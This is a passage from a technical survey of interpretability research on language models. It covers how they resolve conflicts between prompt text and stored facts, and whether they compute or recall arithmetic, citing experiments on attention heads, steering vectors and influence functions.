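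The software around the model determines whether reasoning is kept between turns. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that OpenAI's guidance describes discarding reasoning after each turn, although developers can choose to keep it. They also report that newer Claude models keep it by default, unlike older ones. In the Hangman experiment, keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as many tokens as using a short private note that the software put back into the prompt at every turn.

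Written state is only useful if the model retrieves it and applies it correctly. Baldelli and colleagues also had models play a patient with a secret illness and answer yes-or-no questions about symptoms. Keeping the reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's consistency from 14% to 82%. It raised Qwen3-32B's only from 12% to 16%, even though the same change had raised that model's Hangman score from 4% to 94%.

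## Experiments that set the prompt against stored knowledge

A question about the real world, unlike one about Tim's tea, may have an answer in the model's weights as well as in the text. Suppose researchers write in a prompt that the capital of France is Lyon and then ask for the capital. A model that relies on the text answers "Lyon", and one that relies on stored knowledge answers "Paris". Researchers create these *knowledge conflicts* because the answer indicates which source the model used.

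If the prompt had contained "Paris", the answer "Paris" could have come from either the prompt or stored knowledge. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence and a false one about the same capital. The model gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. Tests that stopped the last position from attending to various parts of the prompt indicated that the model was copying the city from the true sentence. With only a false sentence in the prompt, it had instead recalled the capital from the country's name. Stored knowledge probably still affected which sentence the model copied from, much as it selected the right label in Singh and colleagues' networks.

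A prompt that contradicts a fact is only informative if the model knows the fact. In *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a false statement in the prompt. When such a model repeats the author named in the prompt, it has no stored answer to override. Many studies therefore first ask each question without the false statement.

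### Context heads and memory heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with each other's capitals to make about 63,000 prompts, such as one stating that the capital of Poland is London. For each attention head in Pythia-1.4b, they computed how much its output raised the logit of "London" compared with that of "Warsaw". Some heads consistently favoured the city in the prompt (*context heads*), and others favoured the capital the model had learned in training (*memory heads*).

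Multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the text from 26% to 86% and lowered the share of stored answers from 43% to 4%. A negative multiplier makes the head subtract what it normally adds, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. Pushing the model toward stored answers was harder, and the best result raised their share only from 43% to about 50%.

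The same settings failed on a second dataset, which included facts about products and people. Answers matching the prompt and answers matching stored knowledge both became less common. The memory head most strongly promoted geographical words, so it may have specialised in places.

Jin and colleagues proposed a more general account, in which information about the question first reaches the last position. In later layers, context heads then retrieve "Lyon" from the sentence while memory heads retrieve "Paris" from the model's stored knowledge, and the conflict arises when both add their results to the residual stream. The researchers suggested that the two groups of heads might be mutually exclusive.

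They tested this account by switching off heads in eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Removing context heads raised the average share of stored answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads selected on capitals also affected answers about languages, countries and continents, though often less. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the share of stored answers to country questions rose only from 37.2% to 50.9%.

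An attention head can support the stored answer without retrieving it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) identified two heads in GPT-2 small that strongly favoured the true answer, but they attended mainly to the false word in the prompt and lowered its logit. Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The term "memory head" can therefore refer to a head that recalls a fact or one that suppresses a competing answer.

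### Heads that switch roles

Experiments that varied the conflict cast doubt on the idea that heads have fixed roles. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared a single false sentence with a coherent passage that elaborated on the false claim. They removed heads from a small Gemma model one at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the answer given in the prompt when the prompt contained one false sentence.

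| Head removed | Text's answer, one sentence | Text's answer, passage | Stored answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Two of the four reversed their effect when the sentence became a passage. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although by Jin and colleagues' definition a head whose removal favours the text would be a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

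Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed whole layers. Without a conflict, removing almost any layer made the stored answer less likely, but with a coherent false passage, it made that answer more likely. This evidence is weaker because the stored answer started with a probability of only 0.03 with the passage, so almost any damage to the model could raise it. The low starting probability doesn't fully explain the reversal in individual heads, since removing the other two heads still favoured the text.

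A two-layer model that they analysed mathematically shows how one head can have both roles. Its second-layer head can attend to the country's name and produce the stored capital, or attend to the city in the text and copy it. It gives the stored answer if

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

where C₁ and C₂ determine how strongly the head attends to the word in the text and to the country, and C₃ and C₄ determine how strongly it then promotes each answer. The copying works as in an induction circuit, so it depends on a first-layer head. Removing that earlier head turns the second one from a copier into a recaller, although its weights are the same.

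The effects of interventions don't simply add up. In the Gemma model, removing the most helpful head raised the stored answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, probably because changes in early layers altered what later heads did.

To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues ran the model twice. They recorded the outputs of selected attention heads in the first run, without intervening, and added scaled copies of those outputs in the second. When the prompt contained a coherent false passage, the model's accuracy, averaged over six kinds of fact, rose from 0.2% to 73.4%. The stored facts had therefore remained available even when the passage almost completely determined the model's answers.

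### A single direction for choosing the source

If many heads contribute to the conflict and some change roles, something earlier in the model might control them. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a control in Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on false statements, each paired with an instruction either to use the statement or to ignore it. The fine-tuned model answered correctly under both instructions for 95% of items.

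They then ran each prompt with both instructions and exchanged only the part of the activation that lay along one direction, **u**. They adjusted **u** until the exchange made the model answer as if it had received the other instruction. Once they had found the direction, they could remove the instruction and set the value themselves:

**h**′ = **h** − (**u** · **h**)**u** + c**u**

The first two terms remove the component of the activation **h** along **u**, and the last term adds a new one of chosen size c. The part of **h** at right angles to **u** stays the same. Setting c to 6 makes the model answer from the text, and −6 makes it answer from stored knowledge.

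Changing this one number after layer 16 gave the right answer both ways for 83% of items. The direction seems to represent which source to use, not the answer, because the text's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. This resembles request-patching, in which the middle layers hold a request that later layers carry out.

The same direction worked on the version of Llama that had not been fine-tuned for this task, which got 73% of items correct with no examples in the prompt. Minder and colleagues also found such directions in Gemma-2 and Mistral. A single control is compatible with heads that change roles, because a head's behavior depends on the activations it receives.

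The researchers call the direction fundamental, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They found it using prompts that told the model which source to use, and showed that it can control the model's choice without such instructions. They did not show that models normally make the choice this way. Control also worked better when the model could copy the answer directly. Given (5 + 1) ÷ 2, for example, a model more easily follows a statement that the whole expression equals 7 than a statement that 5 + 1 equals 8, which requires it to calculate the rest.

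### Copying is easier to induce than recall

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) built a steering vector without fine-tuning. They compared activations on relevant and irrelevant texts that contained the same false answer. For example, one question asked which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica). The relevant text placed it in the Americas, and the irrelevant text mentioned the Americas as a source of seeds for gardeners. Because both texts contained "Americas", the difference between the activations should mainly reflect whether the text answered the question.

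The full dataset had 7,642 items covering 27 relations, such as continent and place of death. At a given layer and position, the vector is

**v** = average activation with irrelevant text − average activation with relevant text

and the researchers added it with strength α. A positive α should make the model treat a relevant text as irrelevant and recall the fact. A negative α should make it copy from a text that doesn't answer the question.

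They tested this on two decoder-only models, Gemma2-2B and OLMo-2-1B, and on T5Gemma-2B, which has a separate component for reading the prompt. The questions came from the public collections PopQA and EntityQuestions, and the researchers kept only those for which a model could produce both the true and the false answer. They tested a shift towards recall with texts that directly stated the false answer, and a shift towards copying with vague texts that only mentioned it, such as a line about official logs including an entry for it.

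The table gives the highest accuracy at any layer on PopQA, with the question before the text and the vector added at the false answer.

| Model | Recall after steering, α = 30 | Copying after steering, α = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 46% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 54% for copying in T5Gemma.) Results on EntityQuestions were similar, with OLMo again well behind in both directions. Farahani and colleagues suggest that this kind of control may emerge as models get larger. But OLMo also comes from a different model family, so results from this one model cannot show whether its size was the reason.

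Steering succeeded more often for recall than for copying. The paper's subtitle, "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall", refers instead to how much intervention was necessary. Copying needed a tenth of the strength that recall did, and the researchers could induce it by adding the vector at the subject, the false answer or the last position. Recall returned only when they added it at the false answer.

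Steering in the two directions also affected fluency differently. The researchers measured this by *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is less predictable and often indicates garbled output. Moderate steering towards copying barely increased perplexity, whereas steering towards recall caused sharp spikes. At a strength of 100 in either direction, the text became incoherent but often still contained the desired answer, so measuring accuracy alone would have made this setting look successful.

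In Gemma2-2B, adding the vector at the false answer reduced later attention to that word and increased attention to the subject of the question. The true answer then became more probable than the false one. Changes in the feed-forward blocks were less clear. This suggests that the vector restored recall mainly by interfering with copying, and much less by strengthening the stored fact.

The comparison favoured copying, because steering towards recall had to overcome a direct statement, while steering towards copying had to overcome only a vague one. The prompt also told the models to copy an answer if the text contained one and to use their own knowledge otherwise, so recall went against the instruction when the text was relevant. Yu and colleagues also found recall harder to induce, but Jin and colleagues' pruning increased recall slightly more than copying. The asymmetry is well supported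 for this vector and these prompts but may not hold for other interventions.

### What predicts which source wins

How firmly a model has stored a fact affects whether it answers from memory or from the prompt. Yu and colleagues found that Pythia gave the stored capital more often when the country was common in its training text. Pythia was also less likely to repeat a false capital from the prompt when that capital was a common name, such as Beijing. Larger models gave the stored answer more often overall.

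Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2026 on 31 open models and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models again gave more stored answers, but a country's frequency in text had a clear effect in only 17 models and no effect in the largest, Qwen3-32B. A model trained on enough text may firmly store facts about even rarely mentioned countries. Alternatively, the researchers' general word counts may be a poor guide to how often countries appear in Qwen's training data.

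Size had the opposite effect in the reversed-label experiments, where larger models followed the prompt more closely. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the reversed-label prompts contained many demonstrations of the same reversal, while the prompts here usually contain one false statement about a fact that small models may not know.

#### How the prompt presents the claim

Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage increased the share of answers from the text in all 31 models, typically by 19 percentage points. In the Pythia models, a second copy of the false sentence brought every size to between 85% and 97% agreement with the text.

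The prompt's format and unrelated text also affected the answers. When the prompt asked for the capital in a question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored answer. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, the model gave the stored answer 95% of the time. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's agreement with the text from 29% to 93%, but it lowered one Ministral model's agreement by almost 39 points. Testing a single format therefore can't establish how much a model relies on its prompt over stored knowledge.

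In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied models that accept images. Each prompt contained a false statement in text and a question about a person, building or artwork, which the question either named or showed in a picture. When asked where buildings were located, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer 2% of the time if the question named the building and 83% of the time if it showed a picture. The gap varied greatly between subjects and models, and was small for Gemma-3-27B.

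They propose that the model normally looks up facts about a named building in its early feed-forward blocks, but attention to the conflicting text suppresses this lookup. The model takes longer to identify a building in a picture, so the suppression comes too late. When Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the building's name to the text, stored answers became much more likely. Restoring the original outputs of the feed-forward blocks removed most of that effect, which supports the explanation.

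The prompt can thus override stored knowledge by preventing its recall, without the model retrieving two answers and choosing between them in late layers. Merullo and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT2-Medium, where stating the capital in the prompt removed the "Poland" stage.

#### Whether the model has already answered

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five commercial and open-weight models in May 2026. The subjects of its 450 questions ranged from obscure to well known, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. In one condition, a model read a false sentence and then the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the user presented the false sentence as a new source. In a separate test on 100 of the questions, the models were told to use their own knowledge.

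The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone, well-known subjects | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
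| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the models had not yet answered, four of the five almost always accepted the false sentence, however well known the subject was. An earlier answer made them more resistant, especially on well-known subjects, with Gemini as the main exception. GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time when it was only told what it had said before, compared with 84.0% when its earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation.

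Jeripity Venkata interprets the second condition as making stored knowledge compete directly with the document. But the model's earlier answer is also part of the text, so a model that repeats "Paris" might be recalling it again or copying it from the conversation, as GPT-2 XL copied from the true sentence. The experiment shows that an earlier answer matters, but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

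The effect of popularity also arises partly because the models didn't know some of the answers. Without any document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and the study kept the questions they got wrong. When researchers told Llama its earlier answer, it accepted the false sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. No other model showed a clear difference between the two groups of questions.

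Instructions had the largest effect. All five models gave the false answer essentially every time when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly ignored the false sentence. They could therefore recall the fact, and had accepted the sentence earlier because they follow a document by default.

### Conflicts within stored knowledge

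These experiments assume that a model stores one answer, which the prompt then contradicts. A model can also store conflicting answers because its training data contains contradictions, which is called an intra-memory conflict. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts by training four language models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of those people had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as which university the person attended. They also trained a second version of each model on the same people without the contradictions.

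In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, both versions became more certain of the next word through the middle layers. From about layer 40, the version trained on consistent data kept becoming more certain, while the other version became less certain. In the other three models, the difference also appeared only in the last layers.

The researchers then copied activations from the consistent version into the conflicted one to see whether the answer would change. At layer 44 of GPT2-XL, it changed for 21.4% of conflicts about invented people but only 9.4% of conflicts about real people and events. Heads that specialised in one of the two competing facts were also much more common in conflicts about invented people.

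Pham and colleagues found no attention heads that generally resolve conflicts, and suggest that separate circuits may hold the competing facts. In experiments on prompts, a model can therefore show a weak preference for the stored answer either because it relies on the text or because it had no settled answer to begin with.

### Artificial conflicts and ordinary use

People usually give a model documents because they are relevant and often more accurate than the model's knowledge. They rarely tell it that Lyon is the capital of France and then ask for the capital. Fouilhé and colleagues use the example of football's World Cup, which Argentina won in 2022 and Spain won in 2026. A model trained before the second final should accept a report of Spain's victory, but in a test that uses false statements, the same behaviour would count as being misled by the text.

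The question about France is also ambiguous. It could be about the real world or about the passage, and "Lyon" is correct if it is about the passage. The large effect of instructions in Jeripity Venkata's study suggests that many of these experiments partly measure how a model interprets the request. They are still good evidence that the text can determine an answer, but they are a poor measure of how easily false text misleads a model.

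The choice of test items makes such estimates even less reliable. Farahani and colleagues excluded questions for which a model could not produce both answers. This is sensible for studying the mechanism, but it means the results don't show how common such conflicts are. They also used texts written from templates rather than real search results, which can be long, partly relevant or inconsistent. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Hagström and colleagues in which findings from artificial conflicts did not reliably apply to real retrieved documents.

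Some findings from artificial tasks carry over to ordinary questions. Jin and colleagues selected attention heads using false statements about capitals, then removed some of them while models answered ordinary questions with five retrieved passages. The share of correct answers recovered rose by 6.2% on average.

Many ordinary requests also require both the prompt and stored knowledge. Minder and colleagues describe a user who gives a model an opinion article and asks for its main argument, then for criticisms. The model should draw the main argument from the article. To criticize it, the model needs the article to establish what it claims and stored knowledge to judge whether those claims are right. An experiment that scores every answer as either "Lyon" or "Paris" cannot measure how well a model combines the two sources.

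## Tests for whether a model computes or recalls

A model can look up both "Lyon" and "Paris", one in the text and the other in its weights. But for a sum such as 36 + 59, a model could either recall the answer, 95, or compute it. One test for a learned procedure is whether the model can give correct answers that it never stored. If it uses a procedure, its errors should also match a particular algorithm, and altering its intermediate results should change the answer.

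### Testing two-digit addition

There are only 8,100 ways to add two numbers from 10 to 99. A model with billions of weights has room to store all the answers, and its training text probably contains most of them many times. Correct answers to two-digit sums are therefore weak evidence of calculation. Researchers could remove some sums from the training text of a small model and test it on those. With a large pretrained model, it is easier to test longer numbers than to change the training text, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the model might have a procedure that works only on short numbers.

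Errors are more informative. Children learn to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry 1 to the tens. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, but still gets 32 + 45 right, because that sum has nothing to carry. A model that used this method and sometimes dropped the carry would be wrong by exactly ten, always too low, and only on sums with a carry. A model that estimated the size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately could also be wrong by ten, but sometimes too high, and on sums without a carry as well. If a model had memorised each sum individually, its errors should depend mainly on how often the sum appeared in training. (The swap-tracking models that lost the order but kept the parity left a signature of this kind.)

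A researcher could test whether a model uses an intermediate step in addition by finding the activation that represents "6 plus 9 ends in 5" and replacing it with the one for "9 plus 9 ends in 8". If the answer changes from 95 to 98, the model uses that step. A model that retrieved 95 as a single fact would have no separate representation of the last digit to change.

### Tracing answers to training documents

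Training text is so large that researchers can rarely rule out that an answer was in it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked instead which training documents an answer depends on. In principle, one could remove a document, retrain the model and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so they estimated the result with an *influence function*:

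influence = **g**ₐᵀ H⁻¹ **g**_d

Here **g**ₐ lists how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on the answer, and **g**_d lists the same for the document. If the changes that reduce error on the document also reduce error on the answer, the influence is usually positive. Some changes to the weights raise the overall training error much more than others, and the matrix H adjusts for this. H is too large to compute exactly, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it and considered only the weights in the feed-forward blocks.

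"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" studied two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each version, it ranked 5 million passages of pretraining text by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked the models to do two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, find the slope of a line through two points, or solve simple equations, and the models wrote out their steps.

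In the smaller model, the 500 most influential passages contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. In the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of the sample found answers to individual steps in passages ranked below the top 500, so the low figures for reasoning were not simply due to missing answers.

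The passages that most influenced the models' reasoning often showed how to do the calculation. For 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and all 20 in the larger one, the 100 most influential passages included a formula or computer code for finding a slope. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers. Answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different passages. Similar wording doesn't explain the correlation between slope questions, because it was mostly absent for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

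Relative to the information in the answer, each passage also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models generalise from many documents. Memorisation could have the same effect for very common facts. "3 × 7 = 21" appears in so many documents that removing any one of them would hardly matter, even if the model had memorised it. Memorisation explains the results for slopes less well, because the numbers vary and the same formulas kept appearing. The sample covered only part of the training data, so it may also have missed rare but decisive documents, though Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics.

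#### Checking the estimates by retraining

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training text that taught a model something. They trained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that should teach a particular fact or point of grammar. If only the model trained on the full text learned it, they checked whether the most influential sentences were the ones withheld from the other model.

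For one grammatical pattern, which allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences were of the right kind, but for facts the figure was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, most of the top sentences for a fact like "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names.

An influence ranking can therefore miss the text that taught a model a fact, so the model may have memorised an answer even if it doesn't appear in the top 500 passages. The contrast Ruis and colleagues found is still informative, because the same method found answers far more often for factual questions than for reasoning questions. But the contrast would be misleading if the method were worse at detecting memorised arithmetic than memorised facts.

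#### Teaching a procedure without examples

A more direct approach is to control what a model learns. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) used randomly generated Python functions with invented names. The researchers first trained models on the code of 100 functions along with worked examples, then on the code of another 100 functions without examples. Finally, they asked the models what functions in the second set would return for particular inputs, without including the code in the prompts.

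Qwen3-14B gave the right result 37% of the time, up from zero before training. Neither stage of training worked well without the other. Since the model had seen no worked examples of the second 100 functions, it could not have stored their results and must have applied the code it had learned. It used the function's name in the prompt as a pointer to select which code to apply, so it combined pointer use with a learned procedure. Models sometimes gave the right result without writing out any steps, but less often.

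The models were more reliable when the code was in the prompt. They also needed a special order of training, so the experiment shows what a model can learn rather than what ordinary pretraining teaches it. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports a related result: models fine-tuned on invented algorithms written only in Python could also use them in other programming languages. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) extends influence functions to fine-tuning data, which Ruis and colleagues left out, and scores individual words such as "wait" as well as whole examples.

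The evidence from training data makes it unlikely that models retrieve whole solutions to the reasoning questions, but it doesn't show which procedure they use. A model trained on documents full of sums could learn the school method of addition or a large number of shortcuts.

### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for an arithmetic procedure inside four models, including Llama3-8B. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from prompts with other numbers. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model produced the answer. When the researchers replaced all other activations with their averages, these components still recovered 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct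 answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then examined individual *neurons*, the numbers in the longer list that a feed-forward block computes. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of the model's performance. Many responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers was in a certain range. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

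Several rules support each answer, and each adds a little to the logit of the right one. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The remaining rules could often make up for the missing one. Switching off neurons from many of the rules that applied to a particular sum lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons at random from rules that did not apply.

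The model's errors also fit this account better than the school method. When Llama3-8B got a sum wrong, its rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer than when it got a sum right. The errors did not come from a lack of rules, since the sums it got wrong had, on average, more applicable neurons.

#### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic traced the sum 36 + 59 through its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5. The model seems to have memorised the last digits of single-digit sums, as many people have, but it does not add column by column.

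The component for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that are not obviously about arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. It predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the component for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses the last digit as an intermediate result. The model's use of the same component in such different texts is also evidence against it having memorised each answer separately.

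When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace of its activations showed the two paths instead. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what it computed.

#### Between a table and an algorithm

There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. A lookup table needs an entry for each, and no entry helps with any other sum. The rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5 applies to 200 of these sums, and 55 such rules cover the last digits of all 10,000. A model that has these rules and can closely estimate the total can answer sums it has never seen.

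A general algorithm, such as the school method, uses the same few steps for numbers of any length, whereas a rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't apply to twenty-digit numbers. The model has also memorised the rules, so a collection of rules combines stored associations with computation. This is why Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation of the training data.

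Nikankin and colleagues' conclusion may depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama3-8B treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes column-by-column addition difficult. They note that models that use one token per digit might work differently.

### Candidate algorithms for hidden Markov models

When a task has several plausible methods, a researcher can compare the language model with each of them. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, using sequences generated by hidden Markov models. Each hidden Markov model switched at random between four hidden states with different symbol probabilities, and the language model had to predict the next symbol.

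The researchers tested 12 pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, on 75 such machines. The machines differed in how randomly they changed settings, how randomly they printed, and how many symbols they used. As prompts grew longer, up to 4,096 symbols, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor that knew the machine's exact probabilities. The sequences were newly generated, so the models could not have stored the answers.

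Three classes of algorithm remained plausible after the comparison:

| Class | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Linear *n*-gram | Adds up a separate contribution from each of the last *n* symbols |
| Nonlinear *n*-gram | Learns a contribution for each possible combination of the last *n* symbols |
| Spectral | Counts single symbols, pairs and triples, and uses the counts to update an estimate of the hidden setting |

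None of them matched the language models on every machine and at every length. Dai and colleagues proved that a transformer could carry out any of the three, so they had to look at activations to see which one a model used.

Researchers trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to read the probability of each of the machine's hidden settings, then patched in activations from other sequences. When the machine changed settings slowly and its symbols were noisy, the probes could read these probabilities accurately in the first three layers. Patching those layers did not change the prediction as expected, even when the researchers replaced the whole residual stream at that position, but patching later layers did. The later computation must therefore have bypassed the information in the early layers, perhaps by attending to the earlier symbols again. In OLMo-2-1B, which did poorly on the task, probes could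 also read the probabilities, but no patch had the expected effect.

Probes could always read a simple prediction based on what had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which is what an induction head computes. Changing this prediction inside the model strongly affected the output for machines whose latest symbol almost revealed their setting, but had essentially no effect for machines with noisy symbols. A model can therefore contain the result of one algorithm while using another to produce its output.

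Patches based on the *n*-gram algorithms had the most consistent effect. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the ideal prediction from a limited window of recent symbols. The evidence for this algorithm is weaker than the evidence that the models compute something, because the *n*-gram patches targeted the algorithm's prediction of the next symbol. Changing that prediction may partly replace the answer instead of an intermediate step.

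### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Researchers can also change a rule and check whether the model applies the new one. In base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, 36 + 57 is 115. A model that answers 93 has not applied the change, but it may have calculated the sum correctly in base 10 rather than recalled it. The test therefore shows whether a model can adapt its method to the prompt, although a model that fails may still have a method.

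*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the central rule in standard mathematics problems and replace it with a different one. In its examples, fine-tuned models ignore the new rule and reason from the original one. These examples are selected failures, so they do not show how often this happens.

Newer models also struggle with changed premises. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work out the consequences of hypothetical changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but none came close to a perfect score. All six did better on scientific and technical questions, where fixed laws often determine what follows. The answers are long and open-ended, and the score also depends on how much they cover, so a model can score lower because it left out some consequences, not because it used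 real-world facts instead of the changed premise.

People make similar mistakes when a familiar situation changes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. If a pot of soup is on the stove and someone turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it gets colder. Both people and models often got this second version wrong. People averaged 71%, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. When asked again later, people tended to repeat their errors, so inattention doesn't explain them.

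Studdiford and Lupyan also found neurons in the models that responded to the general structure of a scenario and others that responded to its particular content, such as soup or stoves. The models' answers resembled people's mainly because of the content-sensitive neurons. This supports their view that both models and people rely heavily on matching familiar patterns. It is weaker evidence about how the best models reach correct answers, because DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 resembled people less closely.

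Errors on altered tasks can come from unbalanced training examples. Cook and colleagues invented variations on well-known ciphers that replace each letter with the one a set distance along the alphabet. When GPT-4o was trained on examples that mostly used a few common distances, it was less accurate at some distances than at others. Training on the cipher's code made its accuracy more even across distances, and training on both the code and the examples worked best.

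### Degrees of recall and computation

A model can use memorised facts, partial rules and general procedures side by side. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* therefore recommends asking which mechanism performs a given task, rather than whether language models in general memorise or understand. In grokking, the change from memorised examples to a rule can be abrupt, and the network becomes simpler. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, Nikankin and colleagues found partial rules for arithmetic in the earliest version that could do it well, and the final set of rules developed gradually from there.

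Researchers can place tasks on a scale by how widely a model uses the weights they depend on. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured how much OLMo-2-7B's average error over many texts would rise if they changed its weights in various directions. Changes in directions that many texts rely on raise the average error a lot, while changes in directions that serve only a few texts raise it little. The researchers removed the directions that serve only a few texts from the feed-forward blocks of three layers and retested the model.

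| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, including two-digit sums | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Arithmetic was more fragile than factual recall, although arithmetic is usually considered a form of reasoning. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that precise calculation may need specialised weights. A collection of partial rules would fit the second explanation, since each rule is useful only for certain numbers.

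The edited model could still name a country's largest city about as well as before, but its accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. Common facts may have a more general representation than rare ones. Facts that a model seems to recall may not depend on any particular training sentence. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported a set of facts from the Wikipedia training text, accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some of the remaining correct answers may have been good guesses based on related facts.

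The steps in a single answer can also fall at different points on the scale. Merullo and colleagues gave their model a word problem about the sheep in three cities. After the edit, the model wrote the same reasoning as before and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

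## Whether the distinctions help to make models more robust

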